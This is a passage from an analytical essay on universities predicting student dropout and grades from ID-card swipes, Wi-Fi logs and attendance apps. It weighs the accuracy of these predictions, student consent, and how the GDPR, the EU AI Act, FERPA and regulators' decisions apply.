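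The University of Arizona's *Big Data* (2018) gives a higher recall of 85% to 90%, based on three years of card data. This figure is hard to judge because the university gives no precision for it, and a model can reach 100% recall by flagging every student. According to the university's *Researcher Looks at 'Digital Traces' to Help Students*, Ram had submitted further findings to a journal.

### What Arizona's students knew

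The university didn't tell students that it recorded their card use, and the card's terms didn't mention what happened to the data, according to AZPM's *Student ID Card Research Raises Privacy Concerns* (2018). Kay Mathiesen, who taught a class on digital privacy there, told AZPM that only her most technically minded students had any idea this was happening.

Ram received the records without names or card numbers. The university's research ethics office decided that using such data did not count as research on people, as Arizona Sonora News reported in *UA's lack of transparency sparks concern*. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, objected that students had no choice about handing over the data and should have had the study explained to them first. He thought studying patterns across a whole population was a much smaller privacy problem than giving each student a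 risk score.

An adviser, too, would need a risk score. According to the university, the predictions would ultimately go to each student's adviser, so someone would have to reconnect the anonymous records with names. Removing names protected students during the research but wouldn't protect them once advisers received the predictions.

In 2018 the university was not yet using the card data this way. Gizmodo's *The University of Arizona Tracked Students' ID Card Swipes* first implied that it was, but Gizmodo later published a correction. Advisers received lists of at-risk students based on about 800 other pieces of information, including grades, financial aid and activity in course software. The university said these predictions were about 73% accurate from the first day of classes. If that means the share of students classified correctly, the university would have done better by predicting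 that everyone would return, which would have been 83% accurate.

Angela Baldasare, an assistant provost, told AZPM that the university could add the card data but would first need a wider discussion on campus. She said it would have to tell students about the tracking and should let them opt out.

### From Wi-Fi logs to meetings and grades

A Wi-Fi network can follow students through the day without their having to buy anything. Nguyen, Poquet and colleagues, in *Exploring homophily in demographics and academic performance*, built student networks from routine logs by linking people whose time on the same access point overlapped. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, Das Swain, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging WiFi Network Logs to Infer Social Interactions*, tested how reliable such records are. An invented log line, leaving out some of the fields, reads:

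`Apr 1 10:04:12, 212, 122S-209`

At 10:04, a device belonging to student 212 was connected to the access point in or nearest to room 209 of building 122S. The next entry may come seconds or an hour later, because a phone can drop off the network when its screen locks. The researchers filled the gaps with four rules:

1. If the next entry comes from a different access point within 233 seconds, the student is moving.
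2. If it takes longer, the student stayed near the first access point until then.
3. If there is no entry for more than 76 minutes, the student's location is unknown.
4. Students who stay near the same access point at the same time are together, and a break of up to about 11 minutes doesn't end the meeting.

If student 212 is logged in room 209 at 10:04 and next in a corridor at 10:55, the method assumes that the student spent those 51 minutes in the room. If student 47 was there from 10:10 to 10:50, the method counts the two as together for 40 minutes, whether they were working on a project or sitting at opposite ends of a lecture hall.

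The researchers compared the method with attendance records for 46 students over 34 lectures. When the method marked a student as present, the student was there 89% of the time. It detected 75% of the students who were present, not counting those whose devices did not appear in the logs at all. Students missing from the logs were in class 93% of the time, according to the attendance records, so they were at least as likely to be there as students the method had marked as present. Some of the errors may be in the attendance records, since students can forget to sign in.

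Every student was missing from the logs for at least one lecture they attended, and the median student was missing for five. If a student went to all 34 lectures and was missing from the logs for five, the method would find them in about 22 of the other 29 at the reported rate. A university that treated everyone it couldn't find as absent would record about 12 absences for that student.

The team then studied grades in a computer science course with a group design project. They asked for permission, offered a $5 gift card, and obtained logs that the university had already stored for the semester. The final analysis covered 163 students in 54 groups. The researchers calculated how long, how regularly and in what kinds of building each student met with their group, and used these measures to predict the student's final score.

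The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.75 in the 2020 preprint but 0.24 in the journal version, *Leveraging WiFi network logs to infer student collocation* (Das Swain, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), which reports the same number of students and groups. The lower figure accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores, compared with 56% for the higher one. With 163 students, the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from about 0.09 to 0.38, and it should be wider because members of a group share a project.

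Shared projects can also inflate a result like the original 0.75. Group members have similar meeting records, and they get similar marks because the project largely determines the final mark. If one member is in the training set and another is in the test set, a flexible model can match their records and predict the same mark for both. Keeping each group entirely in one set would prevent this. Whatever the reason for the change, the 0.75 should no longer count as evidence that Wi-Fi logs predict grades well.

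The 2023 model still did better than models based on individual behaviour or on peer feedback, which group members wrote about each other. But Patel's *Wi-Fi Feature Engineering for Detection of Campus Social Dynamics* reports early results from the same project in which peer feedback predicted scores no better than predicting the average score for every student. Patel suggests using Wi-Fi logs for early warning, but the features summarised the whole semester, so they would have been complete only when the course was nearly over.

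### Attendance apps and risk scores in 2019

By then, companies were selling similar tracking to universities. The Washington Post described two of them in December 2019, in an article that the Anchorage Daily News ran as *Colleges are turning students' phones into surveillance machines* (2019):

| | SpotterEDU | Degree Analytics |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Bluetooth beacons and a phone app | Campus Wi-Fi |
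| Reported reach | Nearly 40 schools | About 200,000 students at 19 institutions |
| Main output | Attendance, lateness and early departures | Movements, changes in habits and risk scores |
| Who received it | Professors and advisers | University officials |

Rick Carter, a former college basketball coach, founded SpotterEDU and created its app to check that student athletes went to class. Universities gave the company each student's timetable, and installers put beacons about the size of a deck of cards on classroom walls and ceilings. When a student's phone came within range of a beacon, the app recorded the student as present. The system could email a professor or adviser if a student missed class or arrived more than two minutes late.

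Some professors used the attendance points in grading, and Carter said universities could use the data to take back scholarship money. At the University of Missouri, advisers texted some first-year athletes who were not in class five minutes after it started. Officials could also sort students into groups such as "students of color". Carter defended this as useful for studying who stays enrolled.

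A first-year athlete at Temple University said that the app marked him absent while he was sitting in class and late when he was on time. He spent several lectures changing his phone's settings to prove he was there, and then had to defend himself to staff who believed the app. Carter said staff could correct errors case by case, and a teaching assistant at Syracuse University did this after class. The company's terms did not guarantee accurate data. Even if the app were right 98% of the time, it would produce about seven wrong records in a lecture with 340 students.

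Degree Analytics claimed its software could detect more than absence. It compared each student with a group such as full-time first-years or commuters, flagged unusual behaviour, and calculated a risk score from measures such as time spent at the gym. Its founder, Aaron Benz, said that a student who avoided the cafeteria might be short of food or have an eating disorder, although he conceded the data were not conclusive. Such a student might also cook at home. Technical experts told the Post that these abilities were mostly untested.

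Benz told university administrators that his system could analyse 98% of their students. This probably means that almost every student connects to the Wi-Fi at some point, which is much easier to detect than whether a particular student is in a particular lecture. At Georgia Tech, the logs missed each student in the attendance test at least once.

At a conference in 2019, Benz described an isolated student whom the system had flagged because she left her dormitory only to eat. The university sent an adviser to knock on her door. She may well have needed the visit, but a single case doesn't show how often such visits help, or how many students who were fine were also visited.

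### Does contacting flagged students help?

A warning can be accurate without doing any good, since the student may ignore it or have a problem that an adviser can't solve.

At Syracuse, Jeff Rubin said that attendance at his lectures, which had been low, rose above 90% after he adopted SpotterEDU. This is plausible, because students earned points for coming and knew he would contact them if they didn't. He did not say whether they learned more. The link between attendance and grades in Copenhagen can't answer that question, because it doesn't show that attendance improves grades.

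The share of Arizona's first-year students who returned rose from 80.5% to 83.3% between 2016 and 2017, while advisers were using the lists based on 800 pieces of information. With about 7,000 students in each class, a rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the university also changed how it worked with advisers, and a stronger intake or better financial aid could also have raised the share. The lists contained no data from Ram's study, so the rise is not evidence for tracking by card.

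A randomised trial could separate these explanations. The university would flag students as usual, have advisers call a randomly chosen half of them, and compare how many in each half returned. If there aren't enough advisers to call everyone, a lottery is also a fair way to decide who gets a call.

False alarms make such a trial harder, because most of the students who get a call would have stayed anyway. At the Arizona card model's precision, about 21% of flagged students would leave if nobody called them. If a call persuaded one in four of those to stay, a trial would need about 1,700 flagged students to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The Arizona model would have flagged about that many in a year. If a call persuaded only one in ten, the trial would need about 11,000 students, which would take the model nearly seven years to flag. A university could therefore miss a modest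 benefit even in a well-run trial, unless it combined its results with those of other universities.

### How students respond to tracking

The Post interviewed more than a dozen students and staff. Several students did not mind a system that kept them honest, while others said that adults shouldn't need hall passes. Nearly everyone interviewed felt that the technology was spreading and that they could do nothing about it. There were too few interviews to show how common the objections are.

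Benz said that very few students opted out of Degree Analytics, which asked whether they wanted to help "support student success, operations and security". Students could hardly tell from that wording that the system would track their movements. At Virginia Commonwealth University, which began a trial in 2019, students got a short email about a "new attendance tool" and had two weeks to opt out. About half of those eligible did so after students shared the opt-out link on social media and the student newspaper criticised the scheme. Benz blamed misunderstanding and a "cancel culture" reaction, but admitted that the company should have communicated better.

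At Georgia Tech, researchers asked students in nine course sections to opt in, and 186 agreed. The sections had about 40 students each, so this was also roughly half. Both results suggest that a low opt-out rate is weak evidence of approval when students have barely heard of the system, although the two situations were very different and some of the students who didn't join may have missed the invitation.

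Opting out also makes the data less useful for everyone else, because the data leaves out friendships with people who aren't in it, as happened in Copenhagen. A system that flags isolated students might send an adviser to someone who only looks isolated because their friends opted out.

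## Consent and the law when a university uses such data

Asking every student for permission would answer the complaint that the University of Arizona analysed card swipes without telling anyone. But because a university also marks its students' exams and awards their scholarships, a student whose department asks to track her phone may agree because she worries how a refusal would look, even if nobody would hold it against her.

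Slade and Prinsloo (2013), in *Learning Analytics*, stress the imbalance of power between universities and students in the use of student data. They also note that a student's identity changes over time, which is a reason not to keep a flag from a bad first term on a student's record until graduation. Rubel and Jones (2016), in *Student Privacy in Learning Analytics*, ask who can see the data, how intrusive the collection is, who gains and who loses, whether students keep their autonomy, and whether the practice serves the aims of higher education. A consent form mainly deals with autonomy, so a student can sign one freely and still be worse off because too many people see the results.

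### Four friends, one of whom refuses

Consent has a further problem when the data are about contacts. Suppose a university asks four close friends to install an app that records calls and proximity, and three agree but the fourth refuses.

Student 212's phone still logs calls to student 305, and all three phones detect 305's phone by Bluetooth. The university has 305's number in its student register, so it can identify 305 in the call log and see when the two students talk. It may also be able to work out that the unknown phone near the other three every Tuesday evening is 305's.

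The university can also guess 305's grades from those of the three friends, whose GPAs are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.4, an average of 2.1. In Copenhagen, students' grades had a correlation of 0.43 with the average grades of the people they texted. If the same correlation holds for 305, grades follow a bell curve, and 2.1 is one standard deviation below the usual average for a student's friends, then 305 has about a 50% chance of being in the bottom third, compared with 33% for a student about whom the university knows nothing. If the university flags 305 on this basis, there is about a 50% chance that it is wrong.

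The university has student 305's real grades after the first term, so this guess at their grades soon loses its value. But data from friends' phones can also reveal things the university would not otherwise know, such as where the student spends the night.

The app could protect student 305 by discarding every phone number and Bluetooth signal that doesn't belong to a participant before any data leave the phone. Each of the other three would then have one fewer friend in their records. The university could still make predictions about 305 by training a model on students who agreed and applying it to other data it has on 305, such as clicks in course software.

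Explaining a flag to a student can also expose the grades of the student's friends. Suppose an adviser tells student 305 that the flag came from an average GPA of 2.1 among three friends. If student 305 knows that student 12 has a GPA of 1.9 and student 47 has 2.0, student 305 can work out that student 212 has 2.4.

### Does a university have a duty to act?

*Learning analytics and higher education* (Jones, 2019) proposes informed-consent mechanisms that would give students more control over their data. These would help the three friends more than student 305, who has no control over the friends' phones.

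In *A matter of trust*, Jones, Rubel and LeClere suggest treating universities as information fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in the interests of the people who depend on them. This approach seems to fit 305's case better, because the duty doesn't depend on a signature. It would also constrain a university whose interests differ from its students'. Jones notes in *The Datafied Student* that institutions use learning analytics to save money as well as to help students.

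There is also a case for acting without waiting for consent. One of Slade and Prinsloo's six principles is that higher education must use data. A university that admits a student, takes their fees and then ignores clear signs of trouble has arguably let them down. The students who most need help may also be the least likely to answer an email asking for permission.

This argument is strong when the university already has warning signs, such as three missed assignments. It is much weaker as a reason to collect new data, because a duty to respond to warning signs doesn't require the university to search everyone's phone for them. It also depends on the help being useful and the warnings being right, and most warnings from Arizona's card model would have been false alarms.

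A university may also flag more students than its advisers can see. If a model flags 1,700 students and the advisers have time for 300, the university has a list of 1,400 students it suspects are struggling but won't contact. In *Student Vulnerability, Agency and Learning Analytics*, Prinsloo and Slade look for ways to make students less vulnerable and give them a part in how universities use their data. A university could do this by showing students their own flags and letting them decide whether to see an adviser.

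### The GDPR: finding a legal basis

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, after the Danish study had finished collecting data. A public university in the EU would now need one of the six legal bases in Article 6 to predict grades from data on calls and proximity.

Consent is one of the legal bases for processing personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4(11) defines it as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, interprets this definition in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). It considers consent invalid if people feel compelled to give it or will suffer for refusing. The Board thinks public authorities can rarely rely on consent, and doubts that employees can freely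 agree to monitoring such as workplace cameras. But it accepts that a public school can ask students for permission to print their photographs in a magazine, as long as they can refuse without being disadvantaged.

Phone tracking by the people who mark students' exams seems closer to the workplace cameras than to the magazine, although this depends on how the university runs it. If the university offers tutoring only to students whom the model flags, a struggling student who refuses to be tracked misses out on that offer. Consent is more likely to be valid if any student can ask for the same tutoring and lecturers never learn who refused.

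Even valid consent from three friends doesn't cover person 305. A call record is personal data about both people on the call, so the university also needs a legal basis for using 305's data. Article 14 of the GDPR would generally require the university to tell 305 that it has this data.

A state university would more naturally rely on Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR, which covers processing necessary for a public task set out in law. A private university might instead cite its legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), a basis that public authorities can't use for their official tasks. Neither basis requires consent, but under Article 21 students can object, and the university must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

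The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before anyone accesses information stored on a person's device, such as a phone's call log, whatever legal basis they have under the GDPR. A university could try to justify analysing its own Wi-Fi logs as a public task, but an app that copies call logs from students' phones would need their consent, and students may not feel free to refuse.

### The GDPR: purpose, necessity and automated decisions

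Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR lets an organization use personal data only for the purposes for which it collected them, or for compatible ones. A university collects Wi-Fi logs to run its network. Under Article 6(4), whether it can also use them to predict grades depends on how closely the purposes are linked, what students would expect, how sensitive the data are, and how the students could be affected. Sending students' risk scores to their advisers is only loosely linked to running a network.

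The law is less strict about research, which it treats as compatible with the purpose the data was first collected for if there are suitable safeguards. A team that tests a model on coded data can rely on this rule. A university that then uses the model to decide which students to call is no longer doing research and needs to justify the new use separately.

Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), may be the hardest requirement for a grade predictor to meet. The university may process only the data necessary for its purpose, and the Board points out that consent doesn't excuse collecting more. In Copenhagen, phone data did not measurably improve predictions made from school records. If the same is true at another university, it will struggle to argue that it needs phone data.

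The argument is stronger for predicting which new students will drop out, because Arizona's card data improved those predictions a lot. The university would still have to consider whether less intrusive data would be enough, such as attendance without any record of who was with whom.

Contact data can also reveal sensitive facts that nobody set out to collect. Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of data about matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes data that reveal such facts indirectly, as the name of someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation. Data showing that two phones are next to each other every night could reveal it too. The university would then need explicit consent or one of the article's other exceptions.

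Predicting grades from students' personal data is profiling, which Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person's life. Profiling isn't illegal, but Article 35 would almost certainly require a university doing it on this scale to assess the risks to students first.

Article 22 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It would cover a program that automatically cancelled scholarships, but probably not one that offered tutoring, because a student can ignore the offer.

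Having an adviser approve each decision doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, if staff nearly always withdraw a scholarship when the model flags a student, the flag may count as an automated decision.

Student 305 could use Article 15 of the GDPR to ask what data the university has on them, but the answer mustn't harm other people's rights. The university might have to withhold the grades of 305's friends, so 305 couldn't check the calculation behind the flag. A model that used only 305's own past grades wouldn't have this problem.

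The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in June 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The latest compromise had dropped three of the four main reforms. Under one of the dropped reforms, whether data counted as personal would have depended on who held them. This might have helped companies that receive students' records identified only by code numbers.

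### Is flagging students "high-risk" under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including risk management and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists four uses in education. The table quotes the key words, as reproduced by Media & Learning (2026), with ways of using a grade predictor that might fall under each:

| Entry | Key words | Possible use of a grade predictor |
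|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | "determine access or admission" | Withdrawing a scholarship |
| 3(b) | "evaluate learning outcomes" | Letting a predicted grade affect the final mark |
| 3(c) | "assessing the appropriate level of education" | Moving a student to an easier course |
| 3(d) | "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" | None |

Flagging a student for tutoring is a borderline case. Entry 3(b) includes evaluations used to "steer the learning process". A predicted GPA is an estimate of a learning outcome, and a university that sends students with low predictions to extra classes is steering their learning. A wrong prediction could also discourage a student who was going to pass.

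On the other hand, a model that predicts failure from phone calls doesn't evaluate what anyone has learned. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit entry 3(b) to assessments that count towards a final decision, such as a grade. They exclude systems that track students' engagement and progress and give teachers insights. The examples on the Commission's web page *Education and vocational training* include no system that predicts who will fail or drop out.

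Profiling students doesn't make a system high-risk if none of the four entries covers it. The Act lets providers exempt some systems that are covered, for example if they only do preparatory work, and profiling rules out that exemption. One paragraph of the draft seems to contradict this, because it says that education systems often profile students and that such systems should always count as high-risk, but it is about systems that already fall under one of the entries.

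Under the current draft guidelines, a predictor intended only for offering tutoring is probably not high-risk. It probably would be if the university intended to use it to place students in courses, an example the Commission gives under 3(c). The classification is less certain for scholarships, because the Commission's example under 3(a) is a system that assesses applicants' finances. Having a human make the final decision doesn't change the classification, which depends on what the system is for. The guidelines aren't binding, and the final version may differ. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

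The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment passed in July, postponed the high-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. A high-risk grade predictor would fall under Annex III, so that date applies.

A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Universities would probably have to retrain a grade predictor regularly, since two of the three models in the Washington study failed on the next year's students. It isn't clear whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

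The July amendment also makes it easier to check for unfairness by extending an exception that lets organizations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception now covers organizations that use high-risk systems, as well as systems that aren't high-risk. A university could therefore check, under strict safeguards, whether its model misses struggling students from ethnic minorities more often than other struggling students.

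### What FERPA covers in the United States

American universities face far fewer restrictions. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a 1974 federal law, applies to universities that receive money from the US Department of Education. It protects education records, which are records that directly relate to a student and that the university or someone acting for it maintains. Students can inspect these records and ask for corrections, and the university generally needs their written consent to disclose them.

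FERPA mainly restricts the disclosure of student data, not its collection. It doesn't require a university to ask students' permission before logging their locations, or to show that the data predict anything better than past grades do.

The "school official" exception in FERPA, the US student privacy law, lets a university give records to staff with a "legitimate educational interest" without asking students. The university sets its own criteria for this interest and must publish them in an annual notice. A company can also count as a school official if it does work that the university would otherwise give its own employees, and if the university directly controls how it uses the records. The company can't use them for other purposes or pass them on without permission. A university can therefore usually send timetables to the maker of an attendance app and get risk scores back without students'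 consent.

It is not always clear which phone and location data count as education records. A risk score in a student's advising file surely does. A Wi-Fi log that contains only device numbers may not relate directly to a student until someone matches the devices to names. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that pupils' papers aren't education records while classmates are marking them, partly because the school isn't yet maintaining them. A university might similarly argue that it doesn't maintain logs that it deletes after a few days.

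FERPA doesn't give student 305 a right to refuse either. If a record covers several students, each can inspect only the part about themselves, so 305 would have as much trouble checking the friends' grades as in Europe. The Supreme Court decided in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students can't sue a university for breaking FERPA. They can complain to the Department of Education, which can ultimately withdraw funding. The consent mechanisms Jones proposes would give American students a choice that FERPA doesn't.

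### Regulators' and courts' decisions on tracking students

In August 2025 the privacy regulator in Victoria, Australia, ruled against the University of Melbourne for using Wi-Fi data to identify protesters. Students had occupied a building for ten days in May 2024, and the disruption affected 6,000 students, according to Information Age's *Melbourne Uni breached student privacy with Wi-Fi tracking* (2025). The university combined Wi-Fi locations with security video and student card photographs, according to SBS News' *University of Melbourne breached privacy by tracking protesters' Wi-Fi location*.

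The regulator examined whether the university had properly told students how it would use their Wi-Fi data and whether it was allowed to use that data to identify people. It found that the university had seriously breached two privacy principles. The use of security video was lawful, according to heise online's *Data protection*.

The University of Melbourne said in 2016 that it couldn't use Wi-Fi data to track individuals and only wanted overall patterns for planning the campus, according to iTnews' *University of Melbourne reprimanded for using wi-fi data to identify protesters* (2025). It avoided a formal compliance notice by improving its policies, The Daily Aus' *Melbourne Uni breached found to have breach privacy laws* (2025) reports. The university accepted that it could have told students more clearly how it used Wi-Fi data.

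Although the case wasn't about grades and Victoria has its own privacy law, a grade predictor could use the same kind of logs. Students who agree to tracking for academic support therefore have reason to ask what else the university might do with the data. A university could reduce the risk of other uses by deleting the logs as soon as it has calculated the features it needs.

An American case from 2022 suggests that the Constitution may limit some monitoring that FERPA allows. A federal judge in Ohio ruled that Cleveland State University carried out an unreasonable search when it made a student show his bedroom on camera before an online exam. The ban on unreasonable searches applies to public universities. A court might well object less to recording that a student's phone is in a lecture hall.

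In 2021 Italy's data protection regulator fined Bocconi University €200,000 over software that recorded students during online exams and flagged unusual behaviour. The regulator found that the university had no valid legal basis for processing the students' biometric data.

The European decisions most relevant to consent concern facial recognition in schools. In 2019 the Swedish regulator fined the authority responsible for a high school that had used cameras to take attendance for 22 pupils. The French regulator objected to gates that recognized students' faces. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Protecting Children's Digital Rights in Schools* reports that the students had consented in both cases, but the regulators did not accept their consent because of the imbalance of power between students and schools. The regulators also found that the technology broke the rule that only necessary data may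 be collected.

Article 9 gives facial images extra protection that ordinary call logs don't have, and university students are older than school pupils. But both objections could still apply to a university that tracks phones, because it also has power over the people it asks for consent and can often use less intrusive data.

Penalties differ between countries because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether regulators can fine public bodies. Belgium doesn't allow such fines. In September 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, said that this exemption doesn't cover privately run schools with public subsidies (Rijo, 2026, *Zuid-Kempen school group faces 1,000 euro GDPR fine after EU adviser's view*). If the Court agrees, a private university in Belgium might be fined for tracking that would bring no fine at a state university. The regulator could still order either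 to stop.
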